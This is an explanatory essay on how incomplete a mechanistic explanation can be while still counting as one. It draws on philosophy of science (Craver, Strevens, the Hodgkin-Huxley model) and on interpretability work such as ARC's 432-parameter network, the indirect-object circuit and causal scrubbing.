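# How incomplete a mechanistic explanation may be and still count as one

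## What a mechanistic explanation is, and three ways it can be incomplete

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce something the system does. For example, physiologists explain the circulation of the blood by the way the heart's chambers contract in order and its valves let blood through in only one direction. Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the phenomenon. A useful statement of the phenomenon is precise enough to test, such as "the heart pumps about five litres a minute at rest" rather than "the heart works".

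Nobody has a complete explanation of this kind for a brain, a cell or a large neural network. People build neural networks, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, they design the training procedure, which specifies how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out, after training, what a model has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. It is unsettled how succinct such an explanation must be and how much it may leave out. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

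### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long calculation. Training adjusts some of the numbers in it, the weights or parameters, little by little until the outputs score well on examples, and these numbers then stay fixed. The other numbers, the activations, depend on the input. A neuron is the smallest working unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

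Someone who has the weights can see all of this and reproduce every output exactly, yet still have no explanation. The executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). You can count how many of a batch of randomly generated mathematics problems the language model GPT-5.6 solves by running it on them, but nobody can predict that count by analysing how the model works.

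To explain a behaviour in terms of a network's parts, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that they think carries it out. In a well-known example, a language model correctly completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the field's strongest results, but adds that most detailed circuit analyses so far deal with small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

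The standard test of such a claim is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then reruns the network. If the output changes, something downstream depended on that component, but ablation alone does not establish what the component computes.

### Why one percentage is not enough

Researchers often report how good an explanation is as a single percentage. That figure has to stand for at least three different gaps.

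An explanation can be incomplete because it covers only some inputs. The circuit for "Mary" accounts for sentences with two names, one of them repeated, but we can't conclude anything from it about sentences of other forms.

A mechanistic explanation may also say what a part does without saying how. For example, "this head copies the name" describes the head's function but not how its weights perform it. Philosophers call an account a mechanism sketch if it has known gaps or identifies parts only by what they do.

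An explanation can also be in error. Even if it describes every part, its output can differ from the network's on the inputs it covers.

Suppose three researchers each report that they have explained 95% of a network. Alice has an exact account of 95% of inputs and no account of the rest. Bob's account covers every input, but its answer differs from the network's one time in twenty. Carol has described 95 of the network's 100 neurons, but for all she knows the other five do most of the computation. An engineer worried about a rare failure should react differently to each report. Alice can at least say which inputs to worry about. Bob may not know which of his answers are wrong. Carol's figure counts neurons, so the engineer can't tell from it how many inputs her account gets right.

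In real measurements, the number of heads an explanation needs can depend a good deal on where the pass mark is set. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) followed one model through its training and scored small sets of its attention heads by interchange, a form of ablation that substitutes activity from a different input. Over the second half of training, the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%, while the score of the best pair of heads varied between 93.7% and 96.3%. With a pass mark of 95%, the smallest set that passes has two heads at some points in training and three at others, a difference that can't be seen from the model's accuracy.

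### A network with 432 parameters

All of these gaps appear in a network small enough to print on a page. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which Jacob Hilton of ARC presented in January 2026. ARC believes it more or less fully understands two networks from one family, with 10 and 32 parameters. It failed to reach that understanding of the next largest network it studied at length, which has 432 parameters.

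The task is to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads the numbers one at a time and carries its activations from each step to the next. It has 16 hidden neurons between input and output. Sixteen weights feed each new number to the hidden neurons, 256 connect these neurons to one another, and 160 turn their final activations into ten scores, one for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The phenomenon to explain is that the network is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on zero).

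ARC first rescaled the neurons, which changes nothing in the outputs, and then noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Call their activations n2 and n4 and the incoming number x. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, each step does this:

- new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
- new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

Both start at zero. Here is what happens with the inputs 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 1.5:

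| Input | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The sum in the last column is the largest number so far, and this remains true at every later step. If the sum equals the running maximum before a step, then n2 takes the value of that old maximum, and n4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or zero if it does not. Their sum is therefore the new maximum. (The maximum starts at zero, so n2 and n4 both stay at zero as long as all the numbers are negative.) This is an excellent mechanistic explanation because it identifies two parts, gives a rule for each, and includes a short proof that together they compute the running maximum, up to the rounding of the weights.

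Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same gap, except that neuron 6's maximum skips the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1's skips the number before that. ARC calls these "leave-one-out" maxima. Their use is fairly clear, since removing a number from a list changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, with 22 hidden neurons that form all ten leave-one-out maxima.

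The analysis stalls here, with ARC having described five of the 16 hidden neurons. Those five could be described because they have few strong connections. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, so there is no small group to study alone. The analysis also rounds the true weights, which are only close to whole numbers. Nobody has worked out how much accuracy this loses, and the loss grows as the neurons get more complex.

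The hand-built network does not supply the missing part of the explanation. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, and a one-to-one match is impossible because the trained network has 16 neurons and the hand-built one has 22. The hand-built network is also more accurate. It errs on about 1% of inputs and the trained network on 4.7%, so on at least 3.7% of inputs the hand-built network is right where the trained one is wrong. If the phenomenon is an accuracy of 95.3%, those mistakes are part of what needs explaining, and a more accurate algorithm for the same task does not explain them.

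Five of 16 neurons is 31%. The hand-built network scores 99%, and it can agree with the trained one on at most 96.3% of inputs. All three figures are correct, but none of them measures the share of the network that ARC understands.

### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers took up the problem in the replies to ARC's post. One looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula fits the signals they receive from the rest of the network. The formula uses only the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how many steps ago the largest arrived. It accounts for 99.2% of the variance, but closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader acknowledged that the explanation was missing most of how the weights produce this pattern, ten neurons not yet examined, and how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, which is the network's task.

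Martin Keane found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so the 11 neurons that ARC left undescribed are not redundant. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right. On these simplified inputs, the hidden state follows a spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size separates the cases where the largest number comes first from those where it comes second.

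One respondent asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, with the regularities deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane answered with a partial derivation. Once one knows which neurons are at zero at each step, the ReLUs drop out and the remaining steps multiply together into a single matrix. Each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has its own matrix, 90 in all.

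This is progress on the unopened parts, but it has a gap in coverage. Keane's simplified inputs omit the other eight numbers, and the network makes mistakes only when those are present. We therefore cannot yet derive the 95.3% figure from an account of how the network succeeds on two numbers.

ARC asked for that figure. Its public challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, by deducing it from the weights instead of from sampled inputs, and to do so as closely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to match because ten thousand random sequences, which a network this size can process with very little computing, give its accuracy to about 0.2 percentage points. A lucky guess would not count, because ARC proposes to average a method's error over many noisy copies of the network.

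The challenge still appears to be open. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog had announced no solution, and ARC's published advances since January concern untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide networks of this kind. A prize contest that ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd also uses random networks, and its organisers call methods for trained ones "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". The contest's second phase closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, but even a winning entry would not by itself settle the case of the 432 parameters.

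We therefore have a derivation for five of this network's neurons, a formula that fits a sixth, an account of the whole network that holds when only two numbers matter, and a hand-built network that does the same task better but may or may not work the same way. Does this explain why the original network is right 95.3% of the time?

An incomplete explanation could still count as one if it may omit whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon, but then someone has to show that the omitted details make none. If an explanation only has to reproduce the behaviour, the hand-built network is close to sufficient, depending on how strictly one counts its extra correct answers. Others measure explanations in bits and require that the explanation, plus a penalty for its errors, be shorter than what it explains. ARC's "surprise accounting" is a version of this. On a more demanding view, gaps are acceptable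 only where a proof limits how much the unexplained part could change the result. In its current research, ARC is more permissive and treats the unexplained part as random until somebody finds structure in it. Finally, one can set no general threshold and judge a partial explanation by whether it is good enough for its intended use.

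## The view that an explanation may omit whatever makes no difference

A physiologist can explain the heartbeat without mentioning the heart's colour or the position of every atom in it. Some philosophers of science have tried to generalise this into a rule that an explanation can be complete even if it omits most of the system, provided the omitted details make no difference to what is being explained. The rule is hardest to apply when nobody knows what those details are.

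### Gaps, filler terms and invented parts

Much of the current discussion goes back to Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), whose *Thinking about Mechanisms* analyses how neurobiologists and molecular biologists explain things. A complete description of a mechanism has what they call productive continuity, meaning that each stage produces the next, with no step missing from the starting condition to the end condition. The description can stop at parts that the field finds unproblematic rather than continue down to physics, so a molecular biologist may mention a sodium ion without explaining what holds it together.

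Mechanism sketches fall short of this. Some of their gaps are easy to see because the author has drawn a question mark in the diagram. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), is more worried about gaps concealed by what he calls filler terms. Words such as "encode", "inhibit", "process" and "represent" can name a job without specifying the activity that does it. They do no harm as placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders will think they understand something they don't.

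An ideally complete description, at the other end of the scale from a sketch, includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks that few if any explanations are ideally complete, and that one that was would be too unwieldy to use.

Craver also ranks models by how closely their parts correspond to real ones. A how-possibly model describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it, and how-plausibly models lie in between. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way.

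Gervais and Weber argue in *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models* (2013) that these two rankings are easy to confuse. They define plausibility as the probability that a model is right in what it asserts about the parts and operations, and richness as the amount of detail it gives. ARC's network with 432 parameters illustrates the difference. "The network somehow keeps track of the two largest numbers" is very probably true but gives almost no detail. The hand-built network specifies every weight, yet it is wrong as a description of the trained one. Gervais and Weber conclude that to have explanatory power, a model needs richness about activities (what the parts do) but not about entities (what the parts are made of).

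### All and only the relevant details

Critics have taken the ideal of completeness to mean that every added detail improves an explanation. On that reading, adding the position of each red blood cell would improve any account of the heart. Craver denies holding this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Boone and Piccinini go further in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation usually leaves out a great deal.

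Craver developed a fuller reply with the philosopher David Kaplan, and Siegel and Craver defend parts of it in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. To explain how a system does something, a model must reveal at least some of the underlying mechanism, but it need not reveal all of it, and more details do not automatically make a model more explanatory.

Which details are relevant depends on the question. Craver and Kaplan treat the thing to be explained as a contrast between what happened and what might have happened instead, so a complete explanation contains all and only the factors relevant to that contrast.

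Siegel and Craver discuss a balloon that Anna heats with a hair dryer until it pops. Suppose the air inside warms from 20°C to 60°C (293 to 333 kelvin). The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature in kelvin and R a constant. If the pressure stays roughly the same, the volume grows by about 14% (333/293 ≈ 1.14), which is enough to pop the balloon if the rubber gives way at 10%.

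This is enough to explain why the balloon popped instead of surviving. The explanation must include the heating, the sealed-in air and the limit of the rubber, but it can leave out the gas molecules. The gas law can't explain why the air expanded when Anna heated it, instead of keeping its volume, because the law only restates that fact. An explanation of the expansion has to mention the molecules, which move faster when they are hotter and hit the rubber harder. It can leave out the point at which the rubber breaks, since the air would have expanded in a stronger balloon too.

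In *Depth* (2008), Strevens offers a procedure for finding the details that matter. One starts with a true causal account from which the phenomenon follows, then deletes details or replaces them with vaguer ones for as long as the phenomenon still follows or remains highly probable. The details that one can't remove made a difference to the phenomenon.

Suppose a shelf that can bear 30 kilograms collapses under 41.7 kilograms of books. An explanation of the collapse can omit the books' titles. It can also replace "41.7 kilograms" with "more than 30 kilograms", because the collapse still follows, but not with "more than 20 kilograms", which includes loads the shelf can bear. An explanation of why the shelf gave way within one second may need the exact weight.

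The procedure needs a limit, however, because "Either the books weighed more than 30 kilograms or someone sawed through the bracket" also guarantees a collapse and covers more cases. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means roughly that all the cases an explanation covers should work in the same way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Depth*, the procedure selects the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy. In *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, Hall finds problems in the idea of a causal account "entailing" an event and suggests a different approach to it, so even this careful version can't simply be applied mechanically.

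The view also starts from a full causal account and removes whatever makes no difference. Biologists rarely have a full account. They leave things out because they do not know them, and then have to argue that those things would not have mattered.

### The nerve impulse

The case that philosophers argue about most is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. At rest, the inside of a nerve fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back. Working on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, Hodgkin and Huxley showed that sodium ions flow in during the rise and potassium ions flow out during the fall, because the membrane becomes more permeable first to one and then to the other. Their equation for the total current I through the membrane is:

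I = C · dV/dt + gK · n⁴ · (V − VK) + gNa · m³h · (V − VNa) + gL · (V − VL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which has capacitance C. The next two are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. Each ionic current depends on the conductance, which is how easily the ion can cross the membrane, and on how far the voltage V is from the value at which that ion would stop flowing (VK, VNa or VL). For potassium, gK is the maximum conductance and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at that moment. For sodium, the fraction is m³h.

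Hodgkin and Huxley measured the potassium and sodium conductances, gK and gNa. They had no mechanism for n, m and h, which vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time, so they fitted them to their recordings. For example, n changes at the rate α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β are functions of voltage chosen to match the data. The potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, so the current starts slowly and then rises steeply. The conductance is only 6% of its maximum at n = 0.5, but 66% at n = 0.9.

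They did mention a physical picture that would produce such a formula. If potassium can cross only where four particles are all in the right place, and each is there with probability n, the chance of crossing is n⁴. But they cautioned that the equations' success was no evidence for these particles, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. Hodgkin later recalled that they had hoped to find the molecular mechanism, but settled for a "more pedestrian aim" once they saw that electrical measurements alone could not identify it.

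In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver defends Hodgkin and Huxley's own judgement that their model was not an explanation, even though one can derive features of the nerve impulse from it. In his view, the equations describe how the conductances change but do not explain why, although they incorporate physical laws such as Ohm's law. He says the model, together with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes, amounted to a mechanism sketch.

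Others took decades to fill the gap. In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions pass through proteins with pores and gates, which they called channels. According to Hille, prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's annual meetings from 1965 to 1973 would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications, in effect insisting that it was a filler term. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and sequenced them. The potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape as it opens, but they do not travel across the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley's particles would have. In Craver's view, people could explain the impulse only once they knew such details.

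Levy disagrees in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). A sketch lacks details that would improve it, while an abstraction omits details because they are not needed. Levy thinks the model is an abstraction. It shows how a huge number of molecular events add up to one smooth impulse, and very little about the molecules matters for that purpose. The membrane must contain many gates, each either open or shut. Each gate must let through one kind of ion and respond to the voltage independently of its neighbours. If these conditions hold, n⁴ is the proportion of open potassium gates, whatever the gates are made of.

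Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. Carrier molecules moving the ions across the membrane would have left an electrical signature, and they found none. Temperature changed how quickly the conductance rose but not its maximum, as one would expect if warming makes gates move faster without adding more of them. Straight after their famous caution, they also wrote that simple permeability changes of this kind were "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena.

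The direct test came in 1980, when Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings of single sodium channels. Each channel jumped at random between open and shut, and the sum of several hundred recordings looked like the smooth current of a whole cell. They did not need to know a channel's structure to find this. The same form of equation also works for other neurons. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens used it, with a second potassium current added, to describe nerve cells in gastropods, the group that includes snails.

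Craver and Levy roughly agree on the facts. Craver accepts that the sketch explained the shape of the impulse by changes in current, and Levy accepts that the model did not explain why the conductances change. One could say that they have different contrasts in mind. You can leave out the structure of the channels when explaining why the voltage falls back instead of staying high, but not when explaining why the membrane lets sodium through at one voltage and not at another. Levy finds this diagnosis too easy, because anyone can redefine the question afterwards to suit the answer. Levy would rather ask whether leaving out the structure improved the explanation, and thinks it did.

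The Hodgkin-Huxley equations did explain something in 1952, so Levy seems right about that. But they could safely omit the gates' arrangement in the membrane only because the gates act independently. If the gates had strongly influenced one another, the current would not have been a simple sum, and their arrangement might have mattered a great deal. Hodgkin and Huxley could support the assumption of independence only in part, and direct evidence for it came 28 years later.

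### Which parts, and how far down

The rule about irrelevant details assumes that we already know what the parts are. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not said how to choose them. For example, a neuron releases neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, at one end when it receives some at the other. We could divide the neuron into four chunks and say that a change in the first changes the second, and so on until the fourth changes and neurotransmitter is released. This account is true and causal, but it fails as an explanation.

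Craver has several tests for a real part. Different instruments should be able to detect it, it should exist under normal conditions and have stable properties, and scientists should be able to change other things by manipulating it. Franklin-Hall finds that a quarter of a neuron passes each test, or could be made to pass it. It also passes Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that triggering the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does. Saying that the real parts are the ones scientists recognise doesn't help either, because then the philosopher is only reporting what scientists do.

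Craver's demand that one state the phenomenon fully, including the conditions that prevent or alter it, provides a partial answer. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops the impulse by blocking sodium channels, which we can explain in terms of channels but not in terms of quarter-neurons. By-products can also help. When sodium channels open, a tiny electric charge moves inside the membrane. This movement seems to play no part in signalling, but any correct account of the channel has to accommodate it.

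This answer favours small parts over large ones, which raises another of Franklin-Hall's objections, the stop problem. An account of every atom in the neuron would also explain the effect of tetrodotoxin, along with much that the channel account can't. If describing the neuron's parts improves an explanation, why not describe the parts of the channels too, and then the parts of those?

A channel opens in the same way for a vast number of arrangements of its atoms, so one could reply that most atomic details make no difference. But Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, challenges the idea that high-level causes are preferable because they are "just enough" for their effects. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet card. "Red" seems just enough to explain the pecking, since a crimson card would have worked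 too. But if the only other card is blue, "scarlet" also passes the test, because swapping the cards stops the pecking. The test singles out "red" only if we have already listed the right alternatives.

When we ask why a balloon popped instead of surviving, it seems more sensible to posit one mechanism for the popping than a separate mechanism for each contrast. The contrast then determines which features of that mechanism to mention, namely those that differ from the mechanism that would have produced the alternative. If every contrast had its own mechanism, one balloon would contain as many mechanisms as there are questions to ask about it. Also, a mechanism can produce a balloon's popping, which is an event, but "popping instead of surviving" is not obviously an event.

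The comparison also suggests when to look at a lower level. If Anna heats one balloon and leaves an identical one alone, they differ in temperature, so she doesn't need to look at molecules. If she heats two balloons equally and only one pops, temperature can't explain the difference, so she has to examine the rubber. This rule is workable for someone who already knows a good deal about both cases, but less useful for an unfinished explanation, where the relevant difference may be in the part nobody has described.

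### Testing completeness with a simulation

Baetu, in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), points out that mechanists require an explanation to include all the relevant features without saying how anyone could show that it does. Baetu proposes using mathematical simulations. Researchers build a model from the known parts, with values for their properties, and run it. If the model reproduces the phenomenon in the right amounts and at the right times, the known parts are sufficient; otherwise, something is missing or wrong.

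Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse shows why the source of a model's values matters. They fitted n, m and h to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed. When they then let the voltage vary freely in the equations, the equations produced an impulse of the right size and shape. This is good evidence that the sodium and potassium currents are enough to produce an impulse, but it doesn't support any account of how the gates work, because Hodgkin and Huxley had taken the gates' behaviour from the data. Testing such an account would require values measured on the gates themselves.

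A simulation can succeed even if it contains irrelevant parts or two mistakes that cancel out. The test is therefore better at detecting that something is missing than at showing that everything included belongs.

### What this means for neural networks

Philosophers have recently begun to apply these ideas to neural networks. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should continuously involve philosophers in clarifying its concepts and refining its methods. Filler terms, such as "copies" in "this head copies the name", are an obvious place to start. "Copies" is harmless here if someone can replace it with the calculation the head performs.

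The researchers are in one respect much better off than Hodgkin and Huxley, who had a phenomenon but didn't know the parts responsible for it. Anyone with a network's weights has a complete causal account of the network from the outset, which is where Strevens begins. Deciding where to stop is easier too, because below the additions and multiplications there is only the hardware, which ordinarily makes no difference to the answer. The full list of weights trivially passes Baetu's test, but it fails the demand for *only* the relevant details, so the researchers' work is to find out what they can remove.

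Ablation is a weaker test of whether a neuron makes a difference than Strevens's procedure. Ablation sets the neuron's activity to one particular value, whereas Strevens's procedure leaves the value open and requires the phenomenon to follow from the rest of the explanation whatever that value is. A network may give the same answers with a neuron at zero and different ones with it at 3, so one ablation that leaves the answers unchanged does not show that the neuron is irrelevant.

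Keane's ablations reduced the 432-parameter network's accuracy. The size of the drop may mislead, because an ablation can push a network into states that it never normally reaches. Still, anyone who wants to leave out the 11 neurons that ARC did not describe would have to show that they make no difference, and this evidence suggests that they do.

ARC's account of neurons 2 and 4 is much better. If the phenomenon is that their sum follows the running maximum, the account includes every step, and rounding the weights is legitimate as long as the sum still follows the maximum closely enough. The same rounding may matter if the phenomenon is an accuracy of 95.3%. For that phenomenon, ARC has a mechanism sketch with some very well described parts, and the hand-built network is a how-possibly model.

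How much is still missing depends on which contrast the explanation addresses. An explanation of why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 10%, the rate expected from guessing, could probably omit the details of its rarer mistakes. It would still have to show how the network turns what it has stored into a position when all ten numbers are present, which Keane's account does not cover. An explanation of why the network scores 95.3% rather than 99%, as the hand-built network does, would have to identify which inputs the trained network gets wrong and how its weights cause those errors. The errors may well arise in the undescribed neurons.

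## The view that an explanation is sufficient when it reproduces the behaviour

Anyone who leaves a detail out of an explanation should be able to show that it makes no difference. Biologists usually have to argue for this, but researchers studying a neural network can test it by experiment. They keep the parts the explanation mentions, replace the activity of everything else, and run the network again. If the behaviour stays the same, the explanation has left out nothing that the behaviour needed.

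This is an attractive standard. The researcher doesn't have to know what the omitted parts do, because the experiment replaces all of them at once. Sceptics can rerun it, and two people with rival explanations can compare them on the same scale. The usual scale is the share of the behaviour that the explanation recovers:

share recovered = (explanation's score − fully ablated network's score) / (intact network's score − fully ablated network's score)

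Suppose a network gets 90% of two-choice questions right, and 50% when every component is ablated. If a circuit gets 86% right by itself, it recovers (86 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 90% of the behaviour. Without subtracting the 50% that comes from guessing, the figure would be 86/90, or 96%. The share is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network, and above 100% if it does better than the intact one.

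*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs this formula with a second measure, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. The result should be as bad as ablating the whole network. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John became the standard test case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They worked backwards from the answer, first looking for heads that affected it directly by replacing the activity along one path at a time with activity from a sentence with other names. Then they looked for the heads that those heads depended on, and so on.

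The final explanation includes 26 attention heads, each at particular positions in the sentence. Besides the heads that detect, suppress and copy names, there are some that make the right answer less likely, and some "backup" heads that copy the name mainly when the usual ones are disabled.

GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of this preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They then replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with that head's average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name comes next, but not which name. With only the circuit intact, the average difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's,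 so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

The test that produced the 87% figure left the MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) running as normal. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first one, so the 87% depends on a good deal of computation that the circuit does not explain.

A circuit can also score well while missing half of the mechanism. If a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the behaviour, each will pass the test alone. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. In the model they studied, knocking out all the main name-copying heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

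Wang and colleagues could not test every possible set of attention heads because there are too many. When they removed random sets, or whole groups of heads with the same function, from both the circuit and the model, the two logit differences stayed close. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. Random removals showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

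Their last test was minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in the model. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote passages that repeat both names. One passage mentions Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. They acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

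### Causal scrubbing

Testing whether a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour does not test the descriptions of its heads. If a researcher wrongly labels a head "copies the name", the circuit will still pass, because it runs the network's own head regardless of the label. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test the labels as well.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If two inputs give the same result at some step, the explanation implies that the activity in the matching part can be swapped between them. The researcher makes these swaps and measures how much the network's performance drops.

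For example, suppose a network receives three numbers, and someone thinks part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two checks. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so while the network processes the first input, the method can replace A's activity with its activity on the second. For any part that is irrelevant under the explanation, the method can use that part's activity on any input. It makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all in the same run. A more specific explanation allows more replacements, so it is easier to refute.

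Redwood Research preferred swapping activations between inputs to replacing them with zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never normally reaches. The researcher would then be testing a slightly different network.

Redwood first tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The network is right 99.99% of the time. In Redwood's outline, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that the nesting never goes wrong. This outline recovered 93% of the network's performance. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information lowered the figure to 88%. Adding an account of the third head's inputs instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%.

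The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Redwood measured performance by loss, a penalty that is largest when a network is confidently wrong. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30, which Redwood treated as zero performance. The full explanation had a loss of 1.22, so it scored (4.30 − 1.22)/4.30 = 72%. However, 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%.

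The explanation still has some value. The scrubbed network tends to be overconfident, which greatly increases its loss, but it answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a program that always answers "unbalanced".

The second case was induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and predict that what followed it will follow again. A model that has already read "Dursley" and now reads "Durs" can use them to predict "ley". According to the usual account, a head in the first layer labels each fragment with the one before it, and the induction head looks for a label that matches the current fragment.

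*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tested the usual account of induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads. On text where induction is likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose by 0.053, to 0.213, when Redwood replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs from unrelated text. The usual account recovered 35% of that difference, for a loss of about 0.194. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads guessed roughly this figure when Redwood asked them.

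Redwood then revised the account to let the induction heads match on the last three fragments instead of one, and to allow for three first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current fragment. The revised account recovered 86%, for a loss of about 0.167. A looser version, which let those three heads and the labelling head run as normal, recovered 91%, but Redwood was less satisfied with it because it explained less of how the heads work.

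The indirect-object circuit did worse under the new test. Variengien, who had helped discover it, found that it recovered 50% of the logit difference, again with the MLP layers left alone. It recovered 22% under a stricter version that also restricted what the MLP layers could pass on. The results varied between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the original claims. Many other paths through the model mattered, but there was no good way to describe them briefly.

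Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of such results. One of its developers later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network larger than a toy one, and that researchers should instead test whether their techniques are useful. A commenter replied that explanations of toy networks had been more faithful, including one for a network that does modular arithmetic.

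### Different ablations give different scores

The indirect-object circuit can score 87% or 50% depending on the test, which is a problem if the score is meant to measure how much of the behaviour we have explained.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure to measure faithfulness. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced the ablated activity with activity from another sentence instead of an average, and lower again when they ablated every position in the sentence.

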